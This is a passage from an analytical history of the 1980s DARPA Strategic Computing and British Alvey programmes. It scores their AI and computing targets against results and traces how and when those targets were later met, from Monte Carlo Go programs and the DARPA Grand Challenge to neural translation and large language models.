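Meanwhile the aim of the project had changed. The Good Science Project says the air force itself decided, after an impressive demonstration, to get a working system into aircraft within three years. Roland and Shiman say DARPA ordered the change, which shocked the people doing the work. Their account is more convincing because it draws on Carl Lizza, an air force scientist on the project. A presidential commission had recently recommended that DARPA build more prototypes for use in the field, and the agency now wanted a low-risk product that would run on existing computers.

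Lockheed's engineers responded by replacing an experimental design, in which the expert systems worked together fairly loosely, with a more conventional one that could run in real time. They demonstrated the final product in June 1992. It was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza thought it a failure and wrote that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

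### Naval battle management

The navy got more out of the programme than the other services did. DARPA split battle management into two projects, one at sea and one on land, and naval staff tested early versions of both and told the developers what to change.

The naval project put a system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* in early 1986 to watch for threats to the carrier group and recommend responses. After fleet exercises in May, the navy thought it useful enough to send an improved version on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. However, the system could not keep up with events in real time. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon also had no security clearance, so the navy removed all classified facts before sending the system back to them for improvement. They had to guess what the missing information looked like and use invented data.

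At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers installed a test system in a separate room and fed it the same data the headquarters received. They planned five expert systems there too. The first, called FRESH, tracked which ships were ready and helped to assign them. Its developers demonstrated it in August 1986 with a language program that could recognise 5,000 words, including proper names and naval terms. By 1987 the headquarters staff used FRESH routinely, and it did in 90 minutes what had taken them about 15 hours.

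Work on the second expert system, which compared American and enemy forces, began in August 1987, nearly a year late. Work on the other three, for simulating campaigns, writing operational plans and developing strategy, did not begin until 1988. Roland and Shiman judge battle management a success because it gave the navy two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis.

FRESH had an easier task than the land vehicle. Its data arrived as reports about named ships, and a staff officer could explain how to use them. Hand-written rules suit this kind of work. The land vehicle had to tell shadows from ditches, a skill nobody could explain in the same way.

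The two expert systems were useful, but they fell well short of the system DARPA described in 1983, which was supposed to handle a battle from the first warning to the operation plan and then learn from the result.

### Budget cuts and high-performance computing

Some people who worked on the programme blame budget cuts for its disappointments. In late 1985 Congress cut military research, and in December President Reagan signed a law that required automatic cuts across the government. He exempted his missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other military research had to absorb its share. DARPA had asked for $142 million for Strategic Computing in fiscal year 1986 but got $116 million, of which Congress had reserved $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University.

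The budget figures in Roland and Shiman add up to about $419 million for 1985 to 1988. DARPA's $600 million estimate implied $550 million for the same four years, so the programme received about three-quarters of the expected amount. If the $500 million figure is right, it received over 90 per cent. A smaller workload offset some of the shortfall, because the missile defence programme had taken over the research on gallium arsenide chips.

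The cuts hurt the work on parallel computers. Its 1986 budget fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million within the year, and some applications did not get the machines planned for them. The cuts explain the cancellation of the land vehicle less well, because DARPA cancelled it in fiscal year 1988, when Strategic Computing had its largest budget, $132 million.

A change of opinion about AI probably mattered more. In late 1987 Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI was possible in principle, but that its methods did not scale and the field lacked the fundamental ideas it needed. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, where adding rowers does not help. His office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989.

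Schwartz thought parallel computers were much more promising. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the programme, had begun aiming for a machine that could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second. The original purpose of the parallel machines was to run AI programs fast enough. Building the machines now became the goal, and their main use would be large scientific calculations.

In the early 1990s the White House and Congress made high-performance computing a national programme with far more money, and DARPA moved its work on parallel computers into it. DARPA had published no annual report on Strategic Computing since 1988, and the programme disappeared from its budget in 1993. Squires had drafted a plan for a second phase, but DARPA never released it or gave Congress a formal account of the first phase's results.

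### Scores

The timelines in DARPA's plan ended in 1993, so the applications get until then.

| Target | Score | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle: up to 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Missed | Cancelled in 1988, with a top speed of 20 km/h on a road |
| Pilot's Associate | Missed | Demonstrated in 1992 but never in operational use |
| Battle management for a carrier group | Missed, though partly delivered | Two useful expert systems, but not the complete system |
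| Vision good enough for reconnaissance (1992) | Missed | Researchers still had no single system for all roads in 1991 |
| A trillion operations a second (end of the decade) | Missed | The Connection Machine CM-2 managed 2 to 10 billion on large problems in 1988 |
| Machines with 1,000 processors | Met, on a generous reading | The CM-2 had about 65,000 processors, but very simple ones |

The Pilot's Associate is the least certain miss, because its sponsors called the final demonstration a success. It still counts as a miss because the 1983 plan described an assistant that would help pilots in combat, and someone who knew the final system well thought it did not behave intelligently.

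Roland and Shiman find that speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan, while vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were the greatest disappointments. Their verdict on language understanding is hard to check because DARPA set no test for "substantive understanding" of text.

Expert systems fell short mainly in generality. DARPA wanted a framework that developers could fill with knowledge about any subject, and that could combine several ways of reasoning, cope with uncertain information and hold up to 30,000 rules. Two companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, worked on such frameworks, but nobody got all these abilities to work together in one product. Expert systems did better when developers built them for one task and one customer, as they did at Pearl Harbor.

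Roland and Shiman attribute the overall failure to a lack of "connection". Dozens of contractors built the parts of the programme using different computers, languages and standards, and successive managers tried different ways of fitting the parts together. Plenty of evidence supports this explanation, but it fits the expert-system frameworks better than the land vehicle. Better coordination could not have supplied the vision software the vehicle needed, because in 1987 nobody had software that could cope with ordinary changes in daylight. Roland and Shiman partly accept this when they write that the components had to be invented as well as connected.

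### What else the money bought

Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme as head of DARPA's computing office, wanted it to build up American computer research in general and distrusted narrow applications. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, had insisted on those applications, partly because he needed something to show Congress. Kahn would have chosen other tests, and by his standard the programme did considerably better.

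Parallel computing is the strongest example. When the programme began, most computers had a single processor, and few people had practical experience with large parallel machines. DARPA paid for several competing designs, put the machines in laboratories and helped bring the better ones to market. John Hennessy of Stanford University, an authority on computer design, credited Squires with leading designers past the physical limits of conventional machines.

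The commercial results were weaker. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, sold about 125, only a tenth of them to commercial customers, and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994. The machines were very hard to program, and many seem to have stood idle for lack of software. DARPA had shown that parallel machines could work on real problems, but its planners had wanted them for AI, and most of the demand was for scientific calculation.

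By the autumn of 1988, DARPA estimated that the programme had also helped 120 students earn master's degrees and 100 earn doctorates in computer science. The programme supported MOSIS, a service that manufactured small numbers of experimental chips so that university researchers could test their own designs.

The largest claim concerns DART, a later program for planning military transport. Roland and Shiman report that DART "is said to have" contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. They don't say who calculated this or how, and the claim depends heavily on what the planners would have done without the software. Still, DART fits the pattern of the navy's systems, which also planned from structured data. In 1983 DARPA had mentioned logistics as another possible use for its battle management technology, but it set no target for it.

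## The Alvey Programme: aims, results and official evaluation

Britain's Alvey Programme covered much the same subjects as the Japanese and American programmes, but its planners published hardly any dated targets for what machines would do. Any assessment of its results therefore has to rely on a few figures from individual projects and on evaluators' judgements of vaguer aims.

### How an AI plan became a computing plan

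The programme began as a proposal for AI. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with 61 people, traces it to a four-day workshop at Abingdon in January 1982. There, the British observers from the Tokyo conference, officials and other academics proposed a £250 million research effort focused solely on "intelligent knowledge-based systems" (IKBS). This was a new name for AI, which AI academics adopted to avoid the taint of the Lighthill report, according to Georghiou (2018) in *To every thing there is a season*.

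John Alvey's committee then turned the proposal into a plan for computing in general. Most of its members came from industry, and no university academic joined until after its first meeting. It chose four "enabling technologies": advanced chips, software engineering, IKBS and the "man-machine interface", which covered speech, images, displays and ease of use.

| Area | Abingdon workshop (£ million) | Alvey report (£ million) |
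|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | 65 | 90 |
| Computer-aided chip design | 45 | 25 |
| Software engineering | 30 | 70 |
| Large demonstrators | 30 | 58 |
| IKBS | 30 | 26 |
| Man-machine interface | 5 | 44 |
| Other | 45 | 39 |
| Total | 250 | 352 |

Keliher explains the new figures as a bargain between hardware and software companies. Planned spending on software engineering more than doubled, but chips still received the most. The industrialist who prepared the chip section told Keliher he had simply reused the draft of a planned European programme. IKBS, the original purpose, ended up with 7 per cent of the budget. This figure understates the plans for AI, because speech and image research came under another heading and the demonstrators were also meant to use IKBS.

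Companies and universities were to do the research together while it was still "pre-competitive", meaning far enough from a product that rivals could share the results. The committee never defined the term more exactly. It wanted the government to pay 90 per cent of companies' costs if they shared their results widely. The government agreed to 50 per cent, which kept out many small firms, and paid universities' research costs in full. By the end of 1986 the directorate that ran the programme had committed £150 million to 198 projects involving 115 firms.

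### What the planners promised

John Alvey had wanted to make a business case. By his own recollection, he argued for about an hour at the committee's first meeting that they should consider the market, then became disillusioned and gave up. Ostler (1990) quotes this recollection in *The Alvey Programme*, a review of a memoir by the programme's director, Brian Oakley, and the journalist Kenneth Owen.

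Keliher found no cost-benefit analysis in the finished report, and no overall objective beyond mobilising Britain's technical strengths to improve its position in world markets. Some sections had technical objectives, but many of these were very loose. For example, the committee proposed a programme "aimed at the quantification of software quality and productivity", which meant finding a way to measure productivity, but it did not say how much productivity would rise.

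An official told Keliher that the Treasury examined such proposals with what it called the "Red Jelly Test". Officials replaced the name of the technology with "red jelly". If the argument for public money still made sense, they considered it a bad one, because it would justify supporting anything. The Alvey proposals apparently passed, although another official called the committee's report "slightly amateurish".

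One committee member defended the loose wording by pointing out that the Japanese had put 50 per cent more transistors on a chip during the months the government spent considering the report, so any plan had to be flexible. This is a good reason not to fix technical methods in advance, but a weaker one for leaving out what the results should be able to do, since the Japanese planners had set a target speed for their inference machine before choosing a design.

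Politicians were less cautious. Patrick Jenkin, the industry secretary, told Parliament in April 1983 that the programme would "ensure for British industry secure access" to the technology on which future prosperity depended. In a House of Lords debate the following January (Hansard, 1984), the Earl of Bessborough put the world market at perhaps $237 billion in 1980 and possibly three times as much in 1990. He also recalled Oakley's remark that Britain could become the software factory of the world. Neither politician gave a British market share or a date for reaching one. The 1990 figure was a forecast of world demand, so it could come true even if every British company failed.

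The programme's directors made one economic forecast that can be checked. According to an appendix to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee's *AI in the UK* (2018), they expected Britain's trade deficit in information technology to grow from £300 million in 1980 to £1 billion by 1990. It passed £1 billion in 1984. The directors were right that the deficit would grow but greatly underestimated how fast. The programme can hardly have affected the result, because the directorate announced its first major joint project only in April 1984.

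### The large demonstrators

The large demonstrators were the closest British equivalent to DARPA's three military applications. They were supposed to combine results from the rest of the programme and, in the directorate's words, "open new markets in 5-7 years". The directorate received 22 proposals, shortlisted seven and chose four, then added a fifth.

| Project | Leading company | Estimated cost | Aim | Position in 1987 |
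|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits advice | ICL | £7 million | Apply the social security rules to individual cases | Partly demonstrated in July |
| Mobile information | Racal | £7.5 million | Portable phones, traffic messages, fault diagnosis and secure electronic mail | Similar products already on sale |
| Design to product | GEC | £8.9 million | Go from a design concept to a manufactured part with little human help | Four knowledge bases, not yet fully integrated |
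| Speech-driven word processor | Plessey | £7.5 million | Take dictation, with a vocabulary of over 20,000 words by 1989 | Plessey had withdrawn |
| Networked systems | Several | £4 million from the programme | Let different makes of computer share one large task | Under way at a laboratory in Cambridge |

Plessey's vocabulary target is the only British one with a number and date comparable to those in the Japanese plan. It also called for a larger vocabulary than the Japanese committee's proposed speech typewriter, which was to have about 10,000 words. By April 1986, eighteen months into the project, Plessey and its university partners had built a 5,000-word lexicon. This was progress, but a lexicon only stores information about words, and recognising them in ordinary speech is much harder.

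Plessey stopped work in 1987, when the partners had spent less than a fifth of the planned money. Plessey said it could not raise more money from investors, lacked marketing skills, and had no computer powerful enough to run the system. Late that year GEC was discussing whether to take over. The target counts as missed for Plessey. But only one of the company's three reasons was technical, so the failure is weaker evidence about speech technology than the land vehicle's failure is about computer vision.

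Keliher thought the other demonstrators were much closer to the market and made less use of the programme's new technology. The clearest case is Racal, which began selling an imported hands-free car phone for £2,000 while it was researching a portable phone. Georghiou credits the project as an important step towards Vodafone, the national mobile phone network that Racal launched in 1985, but the dates make this doubtful. In November 1983 the project was still only a proposal for a study, and Keliher's account implies that the main work began in about 1984, only about a year before the launch.

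The design-to-product project started in February 1985 and was due to take five years, so it would end well after the programme that funded it. In 1987, GEC and its partners were already considering parts of it for commercial use, which Keliher took as a good sign. The benefits project had a problem with the department's staff, who saw it as a threat to their jobs.

### The revival of AI research

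Erik Arnold, a consultant with Booz, Allen and Hamilton, evaluated the IKBS programme separately. According to a summary in *Contemporary Cybernetics*, he called it a big success in reviving AI in Britain. When Japan announced its plans, Britain had few scientists and probably only one university department able to do the research.

The later evaluation of the whole programme was less favourable, ranking the achievements in IKBS below those in other areas. The two verdicts are compatible, because a field can gain many researchers in five years without producing much that works, especially if it has to train them first.

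The directorate spent about £33 million to £35 million on IKBS, according to official figures from 1987, compared with the £26 million the Alvey committee had planned. About half of the spending went on computer architecture, including a £16 million project called Flagship, led by ICL, Plessey and two universities. Like ICOT, the programme therefore put much of its AI money into new kinds of computer. One of Keliher's sources inside the programme called the architecture research "probably the envy of the world", but admitted that the British still ended up buying American software tools for knowledge-based systems.

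The directorate also held back some of its researchers by buying them a new, untried British computer, GEC's Series 63. Georghiou recalls that participants compared the British hardware they had to use with a Trabant, and its American counterpart with a Ferrari. Aaron Sloman, an AI professor at Sussex, complained that skilled people had to spend their time on low-level software instead of research. Oakley later called the purchase "an expensive mistake". Ostler notes that IKBS researchers suffered most, and that Oakley's memoir does not estimate the money or time lost.

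### Expert systems in British companies

Sponsoring research did not ensure that companies would use it. In *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins updated a survey written for the Alvey directorate in 1984. They approached fifteen companies and visited fourteen. Most large organisations by then had a team working on expert systems, but the most experienced teams had only eight to twelve systems in operation. A slightly larger group had two to five, and some famous companies had none.

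Most of the systems were simple. A typical one took three months to two years of one person's work, and British companies mostly built them with software for personal computers rather than on expensive American AI workstations. Some were still useful, and companies in the oil industry and elsewhere had distributed systems to more than a hundred sites. But d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins insisted that nothing in business use was "remotely akin to natural intelligence or to human reasoning".

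The survey is biased towards success because the companies were chosen as likely to have interesting experience. It is also biased the other way, because companies kept their most valuable systems secret and talked more freely about the simple ones. Neither bias is large enough to have hidden machines like those in the Japanese plan if they had been common in the industry.

Consultants at Butler Cox (1987) sounded more enthusiastic after interviewing 58 organisations. They wrote that expert systems had moved beyond the experimental stage in many business sectors, and that companies had limited time to gain an advantage from them. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. A dozen small systems in a giant company are past the experimental stage, but they don't change the company much. d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins themselves expected the number of systems in use to rise sharply within a year, but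 their forecast was too vague to score.

### The official evaluation

The government took unusual care to have the whole programme evaluated as it ran. Researchers at the universities of Sussex and Manchester, including Georghiou, followed it from 1983 to 1990. Their final report was *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy and colleagues, 1991). The House of Lords committee's appendix summarises the report's findings under three kinds of objective.

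The technological objectives were to develop advanced but pre-competitive technology. Participants thought the programme had met them and had backed the right technologies, and Georghiou writes that the evaluators also judged them largely met. These judgements should carry limited weight, because the participants had received funding from the programme and the objectives set few performance targets.

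The evidence is better for the structural objectives, which were to enlarge and connect Britain's research community. More than 5,000 people took part, and nearly 200 of the 300 or so projects brought companies and universities together. Georghiou adds that later British and European programmes copied this kind of cooperation. But no significant new research centre emerged, and skilled staff remained scarce. Oakley regretted that many research assistants had come from abroad and went home when their contracts ended.

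The evaluators concluded that the programme had not achieved its strategic objective of making British companies more competitive. They found that companies changed strategy halfway through projects, managed the link between research and production badly, and lacked capital. Leading participants such as GEC and Plessey were losing ground, and a series of mergers did little to stop their decline. Oakley reaches a similar conclusion about his own programme in *Look Back in Alvey*. He lists better cooperation, a pool of skilled people and new techniques among the programme's benefits, but concedes that it had not yet produced many commercially successful products. He blames high interest rates in particular for discouraging investment.

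Critics had foreseen some of this. In the 1984 debate Lord Flowers, a physicist who supported the programme, called its reliance on "technology push" its greatest deficiency, meaning that the planners had started from what researchers could develop rather than what customers needed. Only three major computer users had given substantive evidence to the Alvey committee. Flowers also worried that the defence specialists running the chip programme might misjudge commercial markets.

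The programme was probably too small to rescue the industry even if its research had gone perfectly. It cost the government about £40 million a year, when the trade deficit was already above £1 billion. The decline of GEC and Plessey shows that Jenkin's promise was wrong, but not that the research was worthless or that the companies would have done just as well without it. Nobody followed up the evaluation, which ended too early to settle the question because people who spoke of long-term commercial returns usually meant ten years or more.

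### Did Alvey fail less because it promised less?

| Statement | Score | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-driven word processor with over 20,000 words (1989) | Missed by Plessey | Withdrew in 1987, after reaching a 5,000-word lexicon |
| Trade deficit of £1 billion (1990) | Wrong by six years | Passed in 1984 |
| Demonstrators to open new markets in five to seven years | Too vague to score | No named level of sales |
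| Advances in the four technologies | Too vague to score | Participants were satisfied, but the general aims set no performance levels |
| Better competitive position in world markets | Missed, though it had no figure or date | Evaluators' conclusion |

Alvey missed far fewer AI targets than the other two programmes, mainly because it set so few. Its planners never said when a machine would translate, hold a conversation or drive across country. The favourable verdict on its technology is not fairly comparable with the missed targets in Japan and the United States, because it was based on a much easier test. ICOT would also have done well if its evaluators had asked only whether it had advanced its field and trained good researchers.

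Alvey's industrial aim was about as large as Japan's, and the one project that set a clear numerical target for AI failed to reach it. Because the programme's promises were less precise than Japan's, it adds very little evidence on how well experts of the 1980s could forecast AI.

The programme still led to disappointment, despite its vagueness. The directorate had assumed that a second programme would follow and had planned some of its work to last ten years, but the government thought it had paid for a single five-year effort. Oakley maintained that IKBS was always a ten-year plan, though Ostler, who helped manage that area from 1988 to 1990, says the idea had been completely forgotten by then. In 1988 the government rejected a proposed successor and turned to European programmes instead, and public money for joint British research fell from about £40 million a year to less than £20 million.

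## When the missed targets were met, and by what methods

Machines can now do nearly everything JIPDEC's committee and DARPA asked for in the early 1980s. Most of these abilities came years or decades late, and mostly through methods the planners had not chosen. The table counts each delay from the last date in the plan. Hardly anyone checked the old targets when the abilities arrived, so most of the arrival dates are judgements. A range means the target's wording allows more than one reading.

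| Target | Due | Met | Years late | Successful method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go at amateur 1 dan | 1992 | 2009–2012 | 17–20 | Search guided by random games |
| Translation at the stated accuracy and cost | 1992 | 2016–2023 | 24–31 | Neural networks trained on text |
| Natural spoken conversation | 1992 | 2022–2024 | 30–32 | Large language models |
| 100,000 images, each found in a tenth of a second | 1992 | 1995–2015 | 3–23 | Matching by colour and shape, later neural networks |
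| Driving 50 km across country | 1993 | 2005, or still open on a strict reading | At least 12 | Laser scanners, satellite positioning and learned models of terrain |
| A trillion operations a second | 1990 | 1996 | 6 | Thousands of ordinary microprocessors |

It is hardest to say when the translation target was met. In 2016 Google began moving its translation service to neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values. For some pairs of European languages, the results were soon good enough to meet most interpretations of "90 per cent". But the target was for Japanese and English, which are much less alike, and the committee had also capped the total cost, including human editing. The target was therefore probably not met until about 2023, by which time large language models (neural networks trained to predict the next word in enormous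 amounts of text) had become good translators.

The same models also made conversation possible. ChatGPT could hold a typed conversation in late 2022, and by 2024 people could talk to such systems aloud without long pauses.

When the target for image search was met depends on what counts as finding an image. By 1995 IBM was selling software that searched pictures by colour, texture and shape. But JIPDEC wanted images stored "structurally" so that a machine could reason with them, and that goal is closer to the searches by content that became common around 2015.

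The question-answering target can't be given a completion date because the committee specified at least 10,000 inference rules. Today's systems answer questions in far more fields than the committee had in mind, but nobody wrote such rules for them.

### Computer Go after 1990

The Go target has the firmest date, because programs played rated games against people on the internet server KGS. The report on the *Forty-sixth KGS Computer Go Tournament* lists the program Zen19 at 1 dan. That tournament preceded the *Forty-seventh KGS Computer Go Tournament*, held on 31 May 2009, so Zen19 had reached the Japanese target by then. The table gives a later date to allow for doubts about online grades. By 2012 Zen19 had risen to 5 dan and had beaten an amateur of about 1 dan by three games to one, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*.

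Earlier ratings are much less reliable. Programs rarely entered human tournaments before KGS, according to a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, cited in a note in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. In late 1997 three strong young Taiwanese players each gave the leading program, HandTalk, an 11-stone head start, and one of the players won. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* rates HandTalk at about 6 kyu based on these games. But three games are little evidence, and computer-go.info itself urges caution in drawing conclusions from its list of such matches.

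People had expected Go to be difficult. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called its principles "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess" (quoted in the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*). *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2012) reports that a Go player has about 200 possible moves at each turn, compared with 37 in chess, and that a game lasts about 300 turns, compared with 57. A chess program can look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions roughly by counting pieces. In Go, programs that relied on the best formulas anyone had found for judging a position played like beginners.

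Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers introduced in 2006, avoids the need for such a formula. To judge a position, the program plays many partly random games from it to the end and counts the wins. It records the results in a growing tree of moves and uses them to decide which move to try in the next game. In the basic version, it picks the move with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{W}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{N}}$$

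Here N is the number of games in which the program has tried the move, W is how many of those it won, T is the number of games from that position, and C is a constant. Suppose the program has played 100 games, with C set at 0.5. It tried move A 80 times and won 48, and tried move B 20 times and won 10. A has the higher win rate, but B gets a larger second term because it has been tried less often. A scores 0.60 + 0.12 = 0.72 and B scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, so the program tries B next. Given enough games, this procedure finds the best move.

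The strongest programs added shortcuts. MoGo, for example, also credited a move with wins from random games in which it was played later, which gave the program far more data about each move. With that change, MoGo worked best with C set to zero. Its makers kept some hand-written Go patterns to make the random games more sensible, but they no longer depended on human knowledge to judge positions.

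Go comes close to a natural experiment comparing the effects of faster computers and better methods. Just before the new search method arrived, the best traditional programs were at about 6 kyu on KGS, roughly where the handicap games put HandTalk in 1997, although desktop computers had become tens of times faster since then. Programs using the new method then gained six grades in about three years. Smart Games' *The Many Faces of Go, Version 12* concedes that the new search can beat any traditional program "with very little go knowledge". The company had sold a traditional program for years, though by then it was also advertising a new version that used both approaches.

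Computing power still mattered. The idea of adding randomness to a game without chance dates from 1990, and a researcher had tried it on Go by 1993. But the later programs played thousands of random games a second, whereas a desktop computer of 1992 might have managed ten or twenty. If ICOT had used this method, its program would probably have beaten the traditional ones but still missed 1 dan.

### The DARPA Grand Challenge

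In 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 230 km through the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered less than 12 km. A year later five vehicles finished a 212 km course. The winner, Stanford University's Stanley, took just under seven hours, at an average of about 31 km/h.

Stanley covered four times the distance in DARPA's 1983 plan, but it had an easier task. The organisers gave each team a list of closely spaced points to follow, mostly along dirt roads and tracks, and the vehicle got its position from satellites. The vehicle in the 1983 plan was supposed to work out both its route and its position itself. DARPA was still funding research on fast driving over rough country in the 2020s, so a strict reader could say the target has not been met.

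The engineers in Denver had struggled with shadows and dirt on the road because their software relied on fixed assumptions about what a road looked like. Stanley's lasers measured the ground just ahead. Its camera software used those measurements to keep relearning what drivable ground looked like in the current light, so nobody had to write a rule about shadows.

*ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, calls the Strategic Computing vehicles direct ancestors of the Grand Challenge. The link is clearest at Carnegie Mellon, which built its own vehicles in the 1980s and took second and third place in the 2005 contest. The review also suggests that the mixed results of the 1980s may have encouraged DARPA to hold the contest.

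### A doubling every nine months

The committee put the faster computers of 1981 at 100,000 LIPS and set a target of 100 million to 1 billion. Reaching the top of that range in ten years required a 10,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every nine months. Even the bottom required a 1,000-fold increase, or a doubling about every year. The number of gates on a chip was doubling about every eighteen months, which gives a factor of 100 in ten years. The rest had to come from better designs and from many processors working at once.

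In *An Overlapped Prolog Processor*, Tick (1983) designed a machine for running Prolog on a single processor. He estimated that 450,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS) was well within reach and that 1 million was "potentially feasible". Reaching a billion LIPS would therefore take at least a thousand processors running at the higher speed, even if none ever had to wait for another.

*1983–1993: The Wonder Years of Sequential Prolog Implementation* (Van Roy, 1993) compares the machines that people actually built. One of its tests reverses a list of 30 items, which takes 496 inferences. A 1977 DEC-10 computer needed 53.7 milliseconds, or about 9,200 logical inferences per second (LIPS). Multiplying that rate by Van Roy's speed ratios gives the figures below.

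| System | Year | Type of processor | LIPS on this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEC-10 | 1977 | Ordinary | 9,200 |
| PLM (Berkeley) | 1985 | Special | 180,000 |
| PSI-II (ICOT) | 1986 | Special | 380,000 |
| KCM (European industry) | 1989 | Special | 770,000 |
| VLSI-BAM (Berkeley) | 1991 | Special | 2.5 million |
| SPARCstation with the Aquarius compiler | 1991 | Ordinary | 1.1 million |
| MIPS R3000 with the Parma compiler | By 1993 | Ordinary | 3 million |

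The special machines performed as their designers had hoped. PSI-II fell within the committee's separate target of 100,000 to 1 million LIPS for a personal logic machine, and Tick's estimate proved quite accurate. Ordinary processors still caught up because programmers had learned to translate Prolog into efficient machine code.

Van Roy also reports that the special circuits made KCM 1.6 times as fast and VLSI-BAM 1.7 times as fast. Over the five tests in his comparison, the best ordinary system of 1993 was about 140 times as fast as the DEC-10, a doubling roughly every 27 months. At that rate, ordinary computers become 1.7 times as fast in less than two years, and designing and building a special processor took longer than that. The Berkeley team, for example, began VLSI-BAM in 1988 and had it running most of its tests in November 1991. Van Roy (1995) wrote that work on Prolog hardware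 had "died down since 1990".

On paper, 34 of the MIPS processors would have matched the 100 million LIPS of ICOT's 512-processor machine. This understates the number needed, because reversing a list is unusually easy to speed up, KL1 programs also had to coordinate parallel work, and connecting processors always loses some speed. Van Roy also considers LIPS an unreliable measure because one inference can involve much more work than another. But even if the true number was 100 or 150, ICOT could have reached the same speed with far fewer processors, running software that other people's computers could also run.

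Much the same happened to DARPA's target of a trillion operations a second. In December 1996 the American government's ASCI Red reached that speed with more than 7,000 Intel processors of a kind sold for ordinary computers. Six years understates the delay, because DARPA had wanted signal processors small enough for military use and ASCI Red filled a large room. Both programmes correctly expected the speed to come from parallel machines, but they wrongly assumed that those machines would need special processors.

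### How much computing the tasks needed

The planners blamed slow computers for much of AI's trouble, so this section compares their estimates with the computers that later did the work. The figures for the later computers are approximate.

| Task | DARPA's estimate (operations a second) | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Driving across country | 10 billion to 1 trillion | About 5 billion (Stanley, 2005) |
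| Dictation with 10,000 words | 20 billion | At most a few hundred million (home computers, 1997) |
| Understanding language | 1 billion | About 20 billion for a small language model of the 2020s, about 1 trillion for one the size of GPT-3 |

Stanley carried six computers with laptop processors but used only three of them in the race. DARPA had therefore allowed for more than enough computing power, provided the vehicle had good lasers and satellite positioning. In 1988 a large laboratory machine could do several billion operations a second, but it would not have fitted in a vehicle. Slow computers explain part of the delay in driving, but they are unlikely to explain twelve years of it.

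In 1983, DARPA estimated that handling language would require a vocabulary of 15,000 words and a billion operations a second. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable values and uses each of them in about two operations for every word or part of a word. At the speed of normal speech, that comes to about a trillion operations a second. Smaller models can also hold a conversation, and compared with what they need, DARPA's figure was too low by a factor of only about 20.

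DARPA's larger omission was training, because it assumed that people would write the language program and estimated only the computing the finished program would use. It did not allow for a machine that had to learn the language first, or for the hundreds of billions of words it would learn from, which did not exist in electronic form in 1983. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3, which would take ten million years on a computer doing a billion operations a second and ten thousand years on one doing a trillion.

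### Commitment to hand-written rules

The planned methods still did not work once fast computers arrived, which suggests that slow computers had not been the main obstacle. As *ARPA and SCI* puts it, "the hardware came into existence, but the expert systems didn't scale."

One reason was the labour of writing the rules. The review quotes Roland and Shiman's figure that MYCIN took twenty person-years to reach 475 rules, or about 24 rules per person per year. DARPA wanted systems with 30,000 rules, each of which would take more than 1,200 person-years at that pace. DARPA called getting knowledge out of experts the most time-consuming part of building an expert system. It planned software that would take knowledge directly from experts, text and data, so the whole approach in effect depended on a tool that nobody had yet invented.

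JIPDEC listed six kinds of machine, including improved conventional machines, and intended to combine the best of them, but it did nothing comparable for methods of reasoning. The plan did include learning, but as one of the final goals for the knowledge base and in the form of a machine that would infer more rules. Many of the targets also assumed rule-based reasoning. A team that had to deliver 10,000 rules, or 7,000 rule firings a second, could report progress by writing more rules or running them faster, whether or not this improved the system's understanding. A team that replaced rules with a more promising method would have had no way to report progress.

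This choice explains only part of the delay. If ICOT had committed entirely to neural networks in 1982, it would still have lacked the computing power and text to train a good translator, and it would probably have missed the language targets by nearly as much. The wrong method does explain why so little of the work on rules contributed to the systems that eventually succeeded. It also explains more of the delay in Go, where the idea that worked was more than ten years old by the time it was widely adopted.

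Both mistakes came from a belief that the tasks were smaller than they are, which made hand-written rules look practical and faster inference look like the one thing missing. The committee thought that about 10,000 rules could answer questions in a variety of professional fields. A rule is very different from an adjustable value in a neural network, so 10,000 of one can't be compared directly with 175 billion of the other. But a gap that large suggests that understanding language takes far more knowledge than anyone had thought to write down.

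### Were the aims sound but too early?

In the planners' defence, they were right about what computers would become, and few other forecasts from 1981 describe the 2020s as well. JIPDEC wanted people to describe a problem in ordinary language and have the computer write the program, which is now a common way to produce software. It also expected most users to work with speech, pictures and text instead of programming languages. Both programmes backed parallel computing when nearly every computer had one processor, and neural networks now run on chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

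On this view, the programmes failed because of their timing. *ARPA and SCI* argues this about Strategic Computing, concluding that an agency like DARPA generally cannot make a technology work before "the time is ripe" and does better to watch for maturing technologies and exploit them quickly. The review criticises Roland and Shiman for dwelling on managers and politics when, it argues, the robots failed because the problem was hard and the computers were too slow.

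This explanation of the failure is largely right, but it does not work as a defence of the forecasts, because the planners were mainly forecasting a date. Plenty of people in 1981 believed that machines would one day translate and converse. The committee added that they would do so in about ten years, and governments and companies made decisions on that basis. A company that built its products around the Fifth Generation would have gained nothing from learning that the idea would work in 2023.

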